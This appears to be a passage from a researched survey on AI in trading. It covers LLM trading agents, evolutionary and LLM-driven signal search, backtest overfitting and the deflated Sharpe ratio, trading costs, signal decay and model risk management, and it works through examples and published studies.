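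A year of data is too short to rule out modest skill, since the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide. Wang's tests of individual decisions are more informative. They compared each decision with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. The agents preferred stocks with positive news, but in tests with two of the models they earned just as much without headlines, or with headlines about another company. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

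Luck could easily explain a ranking based on one run per model. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results are roughly normal, six equally skilled models with one run each would typically finish about 12 points apart from best to worst. The actual gap in 2026 was smaller, at 8.7 points. Wang used repeated runs, which average out some of the luck, but most of the difference between models may still be due to chance.

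The agents were more dependable at following instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna was told to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or weak. This instruction cut the share of its portfolio in stocks by about 30 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak by 9.4 points. An agent that follows instructions can be useful to an investor who already has a strategy.

Wang did not test the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and there seem to be no equally careful trading tests of them yet. These models may do better, but greater general ability does not guarantee it. T.J. gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

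## What do evolutionary methods find in price data?

Since the 1990s, researchers have used genetic programming to search for option-pricing formulas and trading rules. The method evolves new formulas instead of adjusting the parameters of a fixed one. In the newest versions, a language model writes the changes that earlier programs made at random.

### How a formula evolves

The program stores each formula as a tree. In 0.4 × (S × T), the first multiplication is the trunk. One branch holds the number 0.4, and the other holds a second multiplication, which splits into S and T. The first generation is hundreds or thousands of random trees.

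Next, the program gives each formula a fitness score, for example 1 / (1 + average pricing error). Formulas with higher scores are more likely to become parents. In crossover, the program picks a random branch from each of two parents and swaps the branches. In the table, T from parent A changes places with σ × √T from parent B. The prices in the table are for the three-month call from earlier sections, which has a strike of 100 and a Black-Scholes price of 3.99.

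| | Formula | Price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.4 × (S × T) | 10.00 | 6.01 |
| Parent B | K − (σ × √T) | 99.90 | 95.91 |
| Child 1 | 0.4 × (S × (σ × √T)) | 4.00 | 0.01 |
| Child 2 | K − T | 99.75 | 95.76 |

The first child scores 0.99, compared with 0.14 for the better parent. But its formula doesn't include the strike, so it also gives 4.00 for calls with strikes of 95 and 105, which are worth 6.89 and 2.06. Its score over all three options is 0.38, so the program needs to score formulas on varied options.

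Mutation changes one random part of a formula, for example by replacing 0.4 with 0.3 or S with K. The program repeats these steps for a set number of generations and returns the best formula it has found.

### Option formulas built on Black-Scholes

Chidambaran, Lee and Trigueros (1998), in *An Adaptive Evolutionary Approach to Option Pricing via Genetic Programming*, first tested whether evolution could rediscover the Black-Scholes formula from simulated prices. They bred 25,000 formulas for up to 51 generations. Even with one of the two best ways of choosing parents, the average error was about 40% for calls with 90 days left and a strike equal to the stock price, where accuracy mattered most.

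They then gave the program the Black-Scholes price, so it only had to find a correction. They ran ten searches in a simulated market with about 25 price jumps a year. All ten formulas had a lower average error than Black-Scholes, although the paper's text says nine in one place. The average error was 3.9 cents for the evolved formulas and 8.9 cents for Black-Scholes.

However, Black-Scholes was at a disadvantage because the volatility it was given was too low. The researchers meant to use the volatility that an investor would measure from past prices, but their calculation left out the average size of the jumps. They got 32.0%, while the simulated prices had a volatility of about 33.3%. For a 90-day call with the stock price and strike both at 50, that difference alone lowers the Black-Scholes price by about 15 cents. The study reports an average error of 16 cents for such options, so the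 program was probably correcting mostly for this mistake.

The correction did not require an evolutionary method either. An ordinary regression that included the Black-Scholes price had an error of 3.5 cents, and a version with separate equations for options in and out of the money reduced that to 1.6 cents.

The experiment shows that the way the program chooses parents affects the error. When it chose parents at random and kept the best formula it found, the average error was 7.0 cents. Breeding only from the best formulas gave 6.5 cents, which is hardly any better. The 3.9 cents came from a method that favoured good formulas but still gave weaker ones a chance. A population bred from a few formulas soon consists of near-copies, and crossover between them produces little that is new.

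Chidambaran and colleagues also tried real options from a few days in April 1995. The table gives the average error in dollars.

| Options on | Evolved formulas | Black-Scholes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 2.26 | 3.50 | 1.24 |
| Novellus | 0.186 | 0.273 | 0.491 |
| CompUSA | 0.174 | 0.181 | 0.174 |
| Digital Equipment | 0.128 | 0.132 | 0.415 |
| Broderbund | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.642 |
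| Best Buy | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.065 |

All ten formulas evolved for the S&P 500 from only 50 quotes beat Black-Scholes, but a neural network did better. The evolved formulas also had lower average errors for four of the five stocks, though two of those wins mean little. For Digital Equipment, nine of the ten searches gave the same errors as Black-Scholes because they had returned its formula. Evolution seems to work better than a network when there is very little data, since the network did badly on three of the four assets with 50 training quotes. As in most of the neural network studies, Black-Scholes had to use past volatility.

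### Why a better price may not give a better hedge

Most of the evolved formulas for stocks were the Black-Scholes price plus a constant times the time to expiry, T, with the constant between 1 and 4. Suppose the three-month call trades at 4.98. Black-Scholes with a volatility of 20% gives 3.99, and adding 4 × T raises this to 4.99, almost exactly the market price. But the added term does not depend on the asset price, so the delta is still 0.520 and the hedge does not change. The hedge needed little correction anyway, because the delta at the market's implied volatility of 25% is 0.525.

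A formula can also give accurate prices but the wrong delta. If a program adds 0.02 × sin(10 × S) to a perfect formula, the price is never wrong by more than 2 cents. But the slope changes by up to 0.2, so a true delta of 0.52 could come out anywhere from 0.32 to 0.72. A pricing test would barely detect the change, but a bank that hedged with this formula would trade constantly and hold the wrong amount of stock.

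Chen, Lee and Yeh (1999), in *Hedging Derivative Securities with Genetic Programming*, preferred a hedging test for another reason. Traders often use Black-Scholes as a reference when they set prices, so a program that fits market prices may copy the formula's mistakes. The researchers evolved formulas on S&P 500 calls from January 1995 and used them to hedge 97 series of calls, each with one strike and one expiry date later that year. For each series, they simulated selling the call and hedging it with the evolved formula's delta, then measured how far the final result was from zero. The evolved formulas had a smaller error than Black-Scholes in 18 of the 97 series, or about 19%.

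The formulas of Chidambaran and colleagues might not have hedged as badly. Chen and colleagues gave their program neither the Black-Scholes price nor any measure of volatility, and they capped the formula's price at 20% of the strike. No call in the January data was worth more than about 10% of its strike, but the index then rose from around 460 to above 600, and some calls reached 36%. Once the formula's price reaches the cap, it stops moving with the index, so its delta is zero when the correct value is close to 1. For the December calls with a strike of 450, the evolved formulas had an error of 30.8, compared with 5.2 for Black-Scholes.

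In the simulated market with jumps, the formulas evolved by Chidambaran and colleagues had less than half the pricing error of Black-Scholes, but they hedged better than Black-Scholes on only 50.3% of price paths.

### Volatility formulas and trading rules

*Selecting the Best Forecasting-Implied Volatility Model Using Genetic Programming* (Abdelmalek, Ben Hamida and Abid, 2009) describes how Neely and Weller used evolutionary methods to forecast exchange-rate volatility. Neely and Weller's forecasts usually had slightly larger squared errors than GARCH forecasts but smaller absolute errors, so neither method was clearly better.

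Abdelmalek and colleagues themselves evolved formulas for the implied volatility of S&P 500 calls from January to August 2003. The inputs were the time left and the ratios of the call price and the index to the strike. These are not really forecasts. Anyone who has those inputs and the interest rate can calculate the implied volatility exactly. The best formula was

σ = exp[ln N(C/K) · √(T − 2·C/K + S/K) − cos(C/K)]

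The formula's typical error on new data was about 4 percentage points. Its volatility estimate barely changes with the option price. For the three-month call priced at 3.99, it gives a volatility of 18.0%, when the true figure is 20%. At a price of 4.98, the true figure rises to 25%, but the formula gives only 18.3%. The formula is short enough to read, but it doesn't show why it should work.

Trading rules can evolve in the same way if the tree returns yes or no. A rule might be to hold the index whenever its price is above its 50-day average and volatility is below 1% a day. Allen and Karjalainen (1999) evolved rules for the S&P 500 using daily prices from 1928 to 1995. After trading costs, their rules did not consistently earn more than buying and holding the index.

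In *The Time Value of Evolution*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) evolved hourly trading rules for futures on the S&P 500, silver and Treasury bonds. A language model wrote each change, and a second program decided how large it should be. They argue that making a rule worse can still be valuable if it leads to better rules a few steps later, so they rewarded the second program for the best rule found over eight steps instead of for immediate improvement.

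Each search tried 256 rules on four months of data, chose one using the following month's data, and tested it once on a later month. The average Sharpe ratio in the tests was 1.32, compared with 0.86 when searches were rewarded for immediate improvement. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.11 to 0.80, but it is probably too narrow, because it treats three searches tested on the same market and month as separate evidence. There were only 30 combinations of market and month. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from one month has a standard error of about 3.5, and the average over all 30 still has a standard error of roughly 0.6. The study is therefore better evidence about how to guide a search than about whether the rules it finds make money.

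### Language models that write the signals

Most random crossovers produce nonsense such as K − T. A language model can instead read two signals written as computer code, combine their ideas and explain the result. A typical system repeats four steps:

1. The model proposes new signals or rewrites existing ones.
2. Other software checks that the code runs and uses no future prices.
3. The system scores each signal by its correlation with later returns across stocks.
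4. The best signals become parents, and the model receives notes on what worked and what failed.

*FactorEngine* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared such a system directly with ordinary genetic programming. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the logic of each signal, and a conventional search tried 20 settings for its numbers, such as how many days to average over. Splitting the work this way saves money. Running 200 rounds cost about $12 and took half an hour.

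Lin and colleagues developed the signals on data from 2008 to 2016 and tested them from 2017 to 2024. They added the new signals to 158 hand-made ones, combined them all with boosted trees, and bought the 50 highest-ranked stocks. The table shows the yearly return above the index after trading costs, for the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies and the CSI 500 index of smaller ones.

| Signals | CSI 300 | CSI 500 |
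|---|---|---|
| Hand-made signals only | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| With ordinary genetic programming | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| With FactorEngine, starting from hand-made signals | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| With FactorEngine, starting from analysts' reports | 19.0% | 8.4% |

Ordinary genetic programming added little to the hand-made signals. When FactorEngine started from hand-made signals, it beat genetic programming by about 1.3 percentage points in both markets, which could be luck. The strategies' returns relative to the CSI 300 had a volatility of about 11% a year, so each eight-year average has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The difference between two strategies should be less noisy, because they share most of their signals.

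The version that started from reports had a much larger lead, but it depended heavily on the set-up. The return on the CSI 300 was 10.2% with five reports and 200 rounds, and 19.0% with ten reports and 400 rounds. Given this sensitivity, a different selection of reports might give a very different result.

Some evidence suggests that the signals improved as they evolved. On the test data, their average score rose from about 0.08 for the starting signals to about 0.13 after eight generations. However, the program extended only the most promising lines to eight generations, and the score does not measure whether a signal predicted returns in the right direction.

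### Does evolution add anything to asking repeatedly?

A language model can also produce many signals without evolution, so a fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Alpha Mining via LLM-Driven Code-Based Evolution*, come closest to this comparison, though they do not give both methods equal resources. Their system, CogAlpha, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They tested CogAlpha on CSI 300 stocks from January 2021 to the start of December 2024 but did not compare it with ordinary genetic programming.

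Asking the model for 20 signals produced a portfolio that earned 7.9% a year more than the index. Adding mutation and crossover raised this only to 8.1%, even though an evolutionary run normally covers 24 generations with at least 96 new candidates in each. The signals became better at ranking stocks but had a lower ordinary correlation with returns. Adding notes on earlier successes and failures brought the excess return to 8.3%. The larger gains came from rewording the instructions in five ways, which brought it to 12.5%, and from using 21 specialised prompts on subjects such as crash risk and liquidity, which brought it to 16.4%.

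Using varied prompts therefore seems to have helped more than evolutionary search. But each specialised prompt also started its own evolutionary search, so part of the last gain may come from making more attempts.

*Lineage-Aware Search Control*, another 2026 system, tries to maintain variety during evolution. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining*, group signals into families descended from the same ancestor. Their program, LineageEvo, chooses a family before it chooses a parent:

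chance of a family = λ · (its share of quality) + (1 − λ) · (its share of rarity)

Quality is the score of the family's best signal, and rarity is 1 / (number of signals + 1). Suppose one family has nine signals and a best score of 0.6, while a second has one signal with a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the second family gets about 62% of the next attempts. The score also penalizes signals that perform differently on training and validation data, which should discourage overfitting.

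LineageEvo's signals had a 28% higher correlation with later returns than those of the strongest of eight rival methods on the CSI 500, and a 13% higher one on the S&P 500. The families were also much more evenly represented than without this rule.

### Had the model already seen the test period?

Checking whether the code uses future prices cannot detect what a language model has retained from its training. This should matter less here than when a model evaluates a single headline, because one formula has to rank hundreds of stocks. But the training data may have included information about which kinds of signals worked in the test years.

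Lin and colleagues used only analysts' reports published before 2017, but the language model that turned those reports into code had learned from later text. They acknowledge that the training data of modern language models extend beyond the study's test period, and point out that all the systems based on language models share this advantage. Ordinary genetic programming does not, so the advantage could distort the comparison with genetic programming more than any other.

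One of CogAlpha's examples shows how much a model can draw on published research. Liu and colleagues describe a signal that began as (high − close) / volume, using a day's highest price, closing price and number of shares traded. After several rounds it became the size of the day's price move divided by the value of shares traded, which is close to a measure of illiquidity that Amihud published in 2002. The final version also applies a function that limits extreme values, but at normal trading volumes the values are so small that the function barely changes them.

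The model's explanations can also be wrong. Its comment on the first version describes high − close as a price rise, but this difference measures how far the price has fallen from the day's high. A person can read these signals and catch such errors, but a convincing explanation is not evidence that a signal works.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, after the CSI 300 test period had ended, so the model's training data probably included information from that period. Liu and colleagues also tested CogAlpha on Hong Kong stocks until December 2025, and the last few months of that test should be new to the model. But they report only one result for the whole period from 2021, and they appear to have used the 2025 members of the Hong Kong indices throughout, which an investor in 2021 could not have known.

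## Why do backtests promise more than trading delivers?

A search program or a language model can produce thousands of trading signals overnight, and some will have done well in the past by luck. A researcher who tries a few dozen ideas by hand has the same problem on a smaller scale. Many backtests also leave out trading costs, and most cover years before other investors knew about the signals.

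### The luckiest of 1,000 strategies

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 strategies on five years of data, and every strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured annualized ratios will vary around zero with a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.447. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best strategy should have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 0.447 × 3.24 = 1.45 by luck alone.

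Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for any number of trials:

SR₀ = s·[(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(e·N))]

where N is the number of independent trials, s is the standard error of one Sharpe ratio, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With five years of data, 45 trials are enough to expect a best ratio of 1. A million trials raise it only to about 2.2.

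Luck inflates results much less in a longer backtest. Over 30 years, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.59. The four-layer network of Gu and colleagues reached 1.35 over 30 years, so picking the luckiest of many models cannot explain most of its result.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are. A rule based on a 50-day average is almost the same strategy as one based on a 51-day average. If every pair of strategies has a correlation of ρ, the expected best ratio is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 1,000 strategies has a ratio of about 0.72, the same as the best of roughly 12 independent ones. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. Because correlation lowers the expected best ratio, it treats the benchmark for 852 independent trials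 as an upper bound. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups similar trials into clusters and counts the clusters instead.

Even counting the trials takes some care. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times. Picking the configuration with the best average means choosing among 12 candidates, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60. The count should also include failed attempts and any changes the researcher made after looking at returns, which published papers seldom report.

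### Why held-back data may not be enough

A researcher can avoid this inflation by choosing one strategy in advance and testing it once on untouched data, but may be tempted to try another if the first fails. In a one-year test, a worthless strategy has a 16% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1. If the researcher tests five independent worthless strategies, the chance that at least one has a ratio above 1 is 58%.

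Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, note that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the years held back for testing and may design the strategy accordingly. Leinweber and Sisk avoided this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results six months later. But a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so their test could provide little evidence of skill.

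*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) warns that choosing the best of many candidates also worsens look-ahead bias, because the winner is often the one that benefits most from it.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected best ratio into a test. It corrects for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution:

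DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − skew·SR + ¼·(kurt − 1)·SR²)]

where T is the number of returns, SR is the measured ratio per period, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Skew is negative when extreme losses are larger than extreme gains. Kurt, short for kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails are, and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over 1,260 trading days. Its daily ratio is 0.126, and the benchmark, SR₀, is 0.092. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 88% if returns are normal. It is 85% if the strategy has many small gains and a few large losses, with a skew of −2 and a kurtosis of 15. If the researcher had tried only this one strategy, the benchmark would be zero and the deflated ratio would be almost 100%.

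The deflated ratio is not the chance that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero, although *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* interprets a deflated ratio of 40% that way. In the example, if all 1,000 strategies were worthless and independent, the best would reach a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.0 in only about 0.4% of searches, yet the deflated ratio is 88%. A deflated ratio of 95% requires a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, when 1.74 would be enough to limit false discoveries to 5% of searches. The test is therefore strict when the count of trials is right, but becomes too lenient if the researcher leaves many of them out.

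Short tests are almost impossible to pass. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), with 545 recorded trials and 139 test days, the benchmark Sharpe ratio for one strategy was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of the strategies came close. But counting all the trials probably made the test too harsh, because most of them produced scores other than Sharpe ratios.

A failed test does not tell an investor how good the chosen strategy is. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) gives a way to calculate a confidence interval for that strategy's true Sharpe ratio, allowing for how it was chosen. Machine learning may require a further correction. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the design of Gu and colleagues with data to 2021 and finds no guarantee that the usual confidence intervals are valid for neural networks.

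### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues also proposed a measure that does not assume independent trials or normal returns. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the best strategy in one part of the data ranks below the median in the rest. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) estimates it as follows:

1. Put the past returns of every strategy tried into a table, with one column for each strategy.
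2. Cut the table into 16 blocks of time.
3. Choose eight blocks and find the strategy with the best results in them.
4. Rank that strategy among all the others in the remaining eight blocks.
5. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks.

If the winner ranks below the median in 7,722 of those cases, the PBO is 60%. Worthless strategies would give about 50% on average, since their performance in one half of the data doesn't predict their performance in the other.

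The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) tests the method of selecting a strategy, not whether the chosen strategy makes money. A set of equally good strategies would have a PBO near 50%, because luck determines their ranking. If one strategy profits from look-ahead bias in every block of data, it will keep ranking first and the PBO will be close to zero. The calculation also needs the returns of the failed strategies, which few researchers publish.

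### A thousand ways to build one model

A researcher who runs a single model still makes many choices. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024) identified seven choices on which published studies differ, such as the algorithm, the definition of the return to forecast, and whether to drop old training data. They trained 1,056 models for US stocks, covering all the combinations, and formed a value-weighted long-short portfolio from each.

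Depending on the design of the machine-learning model, the average return from 1987 to 2021 ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month and the yearly Sharpe ratio from 0.08 to 1.82, according to Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. A dollar invested in 1987 would have become $0.94 with the worst design and $2,652 with the best. These returns exclude trading costs, according to Robeco's *Better by design* (2024).

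A standard error measures how much a result might change with a different sample of data. Economists call the variation between reasonable designs the non-standard error, and here it was 1.59 times as large. If the two kinds of error are independent, the total uncertainty is √(1 + 1.59²) = 1.88 times the standard error. A return three standard errors above zero is then only 1.6 times its total uncertainty.

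Luck is not the main reason for the best result, a Sharpe ratio of 1.82. Over 35 years, the best of 1,056 worthless and independent strategies would have a ratio of only about 0.55. But the best design used signals before anyone had published them. Restricting the models to signals already published lowered returns by 0.52 percentage points a month. Training on all past data instead of a fixed-length window raised them by 0.20 points. Complex models beat linear ones only under certain designs, such as when they forecast returns relative to the market.

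A second study, by Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal, compared 1,152 strategies. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* reports that the variation between designs was again often larger than the standard error, and that it remained sizeable after the researchers fixed some of the most important choices. A sensible response is to report results for several weightings and size limits, or to average the forecasts of many models. In the test by Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach, averaged forecasts did better than most single algorithms.

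The choice of backtesting software can also change the result. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for repeated trials and still have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs.

### What trading costs

Suppose a fund holds $10 million of stocks and has sold another $10 million short. Each month it replaces 65% of each side, which takes $6.5 million of sales and $6.5 million of purchases per side, or $26 million of trades in total. The backtest shows a monthly profit of $100,000 before trading costs. If trading costs 0.10% of the value traded, the fund pays $26,000 and keeps $74,000. At 0.38%, it pays $98,800 and keeps $1,200.

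Part of that cost is the gap between buying and selling prices. The rest is price impact, which occurs when a large purchase pushes the price up before the fund has finished buying. *Trading Volume Alpha* (Goyenko, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) stresses that costs depend on the size of the trade and on who is trading, which makes them hard to predict. If half of the 0.10% is price impact, and that half grows in proportion to the size of the trade, the fund would no longer make a profit with $67 million on each side. A backtest that assumes the same percentage cost at every size would still show one.

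Short selling adds a fee for borrowing the shares. A fee of 6% a year costs $0.50 a month for every $100 sold short, which would reduce the smaller fund's $0.74 to $0.24. The lender can also ask for the shares back at a bad moment, and some shares cannot be borrowed.

### How much of the profit survives

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, tested whether machine-learning profits depend on stocks that are hard to trade. Before any restrictions, value-weighted long-short portfolios earned 0.95% to 2.18% a month in US data from 1987 to 2017, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023). Ng's *The Limitations of Using Artificial Intelligence to Pick Stocks* reports that the profit fell by 62% when the researchers excluded the smallest companies (microcaps), by 68% when they excluded companies with no Standard & Poor's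 credit rating, and by 80% when they excluded distressed companies around a rating downgrade.

These restrictions show where the profit came from, but some are stricter than a real investor would face. For example, a fund can buy shares in a company without a credit rating. If "around" a downgrade includes the months before it, no investor could have known which companies to avoid. Simpler forecasting methods lost a similar proportion of their profit, so the problem is not specific to machine learning. Avramov and colleagues also found that the learned signals remained profitable in recent years and for the stocks the portfolio bought.

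*The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, by Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, disagrees about how much trading costs matter. It combines up to 320 published signals, uses each only after its publication, and tests value-weighted portfolios from 2005 to 2021. The t-statistic in the table is the average return divided by its standard error.

| Model | Monthly return before costs | After costs | t-statistic after costs |
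|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.48% | 0.29% | 0.79 |
| Elastic net | 0.83% | 0.64% | 2.43 |
| Network, two layers | 0.82% | 0.57% | 1.75 |
| Network, three layers | 1.01% | 0.75% | 2.25 |
| Network, four layers | 0.92% | 0.66% | 1.92 |
| Network, five layers | 0.66% | 0.40% | 1.17 |
| LSTM, one layer | 1.63% | 1.42% | 3.99 |
| LSTM, two layers | 1.27% | 1.06% | 3.30 |
| Average of all networks | 1.07% | 0.83% | 2.56 |

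Trading costs reduced returns by only 0.19 to 0.26 percentage points a month, because trading in US stocks has become much cheaper. Leaving out the smallest fifth of companies lowered the return after costs by 0.10 points on average, or about 14%. That drop is much smaller than the 62% in the earlier study, probably because the period is more recent and the two studies built their portfolios differently.

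The LSTM's 1.42% is the best of nine results, but picking the best of nine doesn't explain a t-statistic as high as 3.99. Much of its lead came from the financial crisis, when it avoided the heavy losses that most other models had in 2009. The average of all networks is a safer guide. Its t-statistic implies a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.62 after costs, slightly below the stock market's 0.69 over the same period. The networks' average could still be useful to someone who owns stocks, because its returns depend little on the market. The estimated costs cover only the gap between buying and selling prices, not borrowing fees or the price impact of large trades.

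In Esakia and Goltz's study, a neural network with 94 signals earned 3.63% a month in the usual academic setting and 0.79% in a realistic one, Systematically Biased reports. Swedroe (2026), in *Machine Learning in Investing*, gives an intermediate figure of about 1.45%, before trading costs but after excluding microcaps (tiny companies) and signals not yet published at the time. These two exclusions therefore account for about three quarters of the decline, and trading costs for the other quarter.

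That quarter would have been larger if the strategy had ignored costs when choosing trades. Taking them into account reduced costs by 66% to 72% but turnover by only 25% to 40%, so the strategy must have avoided the most expensive trades. In *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2024) go further and train the model to choose the portfolio directly, with trading costs included in its objective. They explain in an earlier version that models trained without costs rely too heavily on short-lived signals in small stocks.

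Without short selling, the realistic gain in Esakia and Goltz's study was only 0.27% a month, and achieving it required both the large set of signals and the neural network. In a review for practitioners, Blitz, Hoogteijling and colleagues (2023) similarly find that practical limits reduce machine learning's advantage, but they expect it to help investors who test carefully.

### Signals fade once they are public

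McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that returns fall after publication. Chen and Velikov (2023) gave a harsher estimate. Azevedo and colleagues report that it puts the expected return, after trading costs and decay, at about 0.10% a month for even the strongest single signals and about 0.20% for simple combinations of all known signals. The estimate also accounts for the change in trading after US exchanges began quoting prices in cents, which made it cheaper for traders to correct mispricing. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach found that all their models did worse in recent years, particularly after 2004.

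Decay reduces profit after costs by a larger proportion than profit before costs. If the fund's monthly profit before costs halves from $1.00 to $0.50 and trading still costs $0.26, profit after costs falls by about two thirds, from $0.74 to $0.24.

A backtest can partly account for this by using each signal only from its publication date, as Azevedo and colleagues did. Their networks still earned much more than Chen and Velikov's simple combinations, which suggests that investors had not yet competed away the gain from combining signals in complex ways. But the methods for combining signals also became public when Gu and colleagues released their comparison in 2018, so a test that ends in 2021 covers only about three years in which other investors could have copied them.

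### The record of funds that use AI

Live returns avoid most of these problems, since a fund cannot go back and choose a different strategy. But the public record of AI-driven funds is limited and hard to interpret. Lecture slides from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, describe an index of hedge funds that use artificial intelligence and machine learning in their trading. That definition could include a fund whose neural network picks every stock and one that uses machine learning only to time its orders. A fund also has a marketing reason to call itself AI-driven, though a competitor using the same methods may prefer not to.

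The average return of surviving funds overstates the return of all funds, because the worst ones close. Suppose 100 funds have an average return of 5%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the bottom 20 shut down. If returns are roughly normal, the other 80 have an average of about 8.5%, although none of them has improved. Funds that join an index only after a few good years add to the bias if the index includes their earlier results.

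Companies' own claims are also difficult to check. Ng reports BlackRock's claim that its AI algorithms consistently beat portfolios run by human stock pickers. BlackRock is the world's largest money manager, but an investor would also want to know whether the algorithms beat a cheap index fund after fees. The returns of quantitative funds in general are not conclusive evidence about AI either. MSCI's *Transparency and Insights into Nonlinear Factor Effects Through Market Regimes* describes persistent losses at quantitative stock strategies in the summer of 2025, but many of those strategies do not rely on machine learning.

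Public evidence may also understate what is possible. A firm with a profitable method has good reason to hide it, since competitors who copied it would eliminate the profit. In the earlier example, price impact limits the fund's profit to roughly $145,000 a month, which it earns with about $33 million on each side. A firm that found such a strategy could trade it with its own money and would gain nothing by publishing it or admitting outside investors. Academic papers therefore probably miss some of the best methods, along with the private data and cheaper trading that make them work.

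Secrecy also hides failures. Bailey and colleagues point out that managers raising money for a new fund have little incentive to reveal how many strategies they tried. An outsider who sees only an impressive backtest cannot tell a firm with a method that works from one that tested 1,000 worthless strategies and kept the best.

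## What goes wrong when a firm relies on such a model, and who checks it?

A model can pass a properly run backtest and still lose money once a firm relies on it. US bank regulators call this danger "model risk". The Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs is risky if a bank misuses it.

### When the market changes

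The usual warning sign of a new regime is a rise in the model's errors. How soon a firm notices depends on what the model does. An options desk can compare its network's prices with thousands of quotes a day, so if the typical error doubles from $4 to $8, the desk will know by the evening. A stock-picking fund has much less data to judge by. If its strategy's true Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to zero, it will take about four years for the live record to drop two standard errors below the old figure.

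The fund therefore needs limits that take effect before anyone knows what is wrong. It might halve its positions whenever it is 10% below its previous peak. This rule will sometimes reduce positions in a strategy that still works. Even a working strategy, with a volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 1, spends about 14% of its time at least 10% below its peak.

An options desk can also switch to a simpler model, such as Black-Scholes with current implied volatilities, if it has kept that model running. The Federal Reserve's guidance also mentions overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output.

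### Inputs outside the training range

Pricing networks trained at one level of volatility can fail at another, and a firm can catch this by checking each input against its range in the training data. That check misses unusual combinations. For two inputs x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with a correlation of ρ, a better measure is the squared distance

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

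Suppose a hedging program reads the index's daily return and the change in implied volatility, which have a correlation of −0.8. If the index falls by two standard deviations and volatility rises by two, the squared Mahalanobis distance d², which measures how unusual the pair is given that correlation, is 4.4. With normally distributed inputs, about one day in nine is at least that unusual. If both fall by two, each number still looks ordinary on its own, but d² is 40, which should happen about once in 500 million days. Such strange days are more common than that in real markets, but the program will have had almost no examples to learn from.

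When d² exceeds some threshold, the firm can replace the model's output with a simple formula or a person's judgment. Capping the model's output is less safe, because a price cap ruined the hedges of some evolved option formulas.

### False confidence

A model's estimate of its own accuracy can also be wrong. If its 90% ranges contain only 70% of outcomes, they are too narrow. Disagreement between networks trained from different random starting points is another warning sign, but agreement is weak reassurance, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

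An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says that before the 2008 crisis banks relied on models that underestimated correlations under extreme stress. Such an error can make a portfolio look much safer than it is. A portfolio of 100 equal positions, each with a volatility of 10%, has a volatility of 3.3% if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, but 7.8% if the correlation is 0.6. A bank that set its limits using the first figure would be taking more than twice the risk it intended if correlations rose to 0.6. Stress tests with higher correlations would show the problem in advance.

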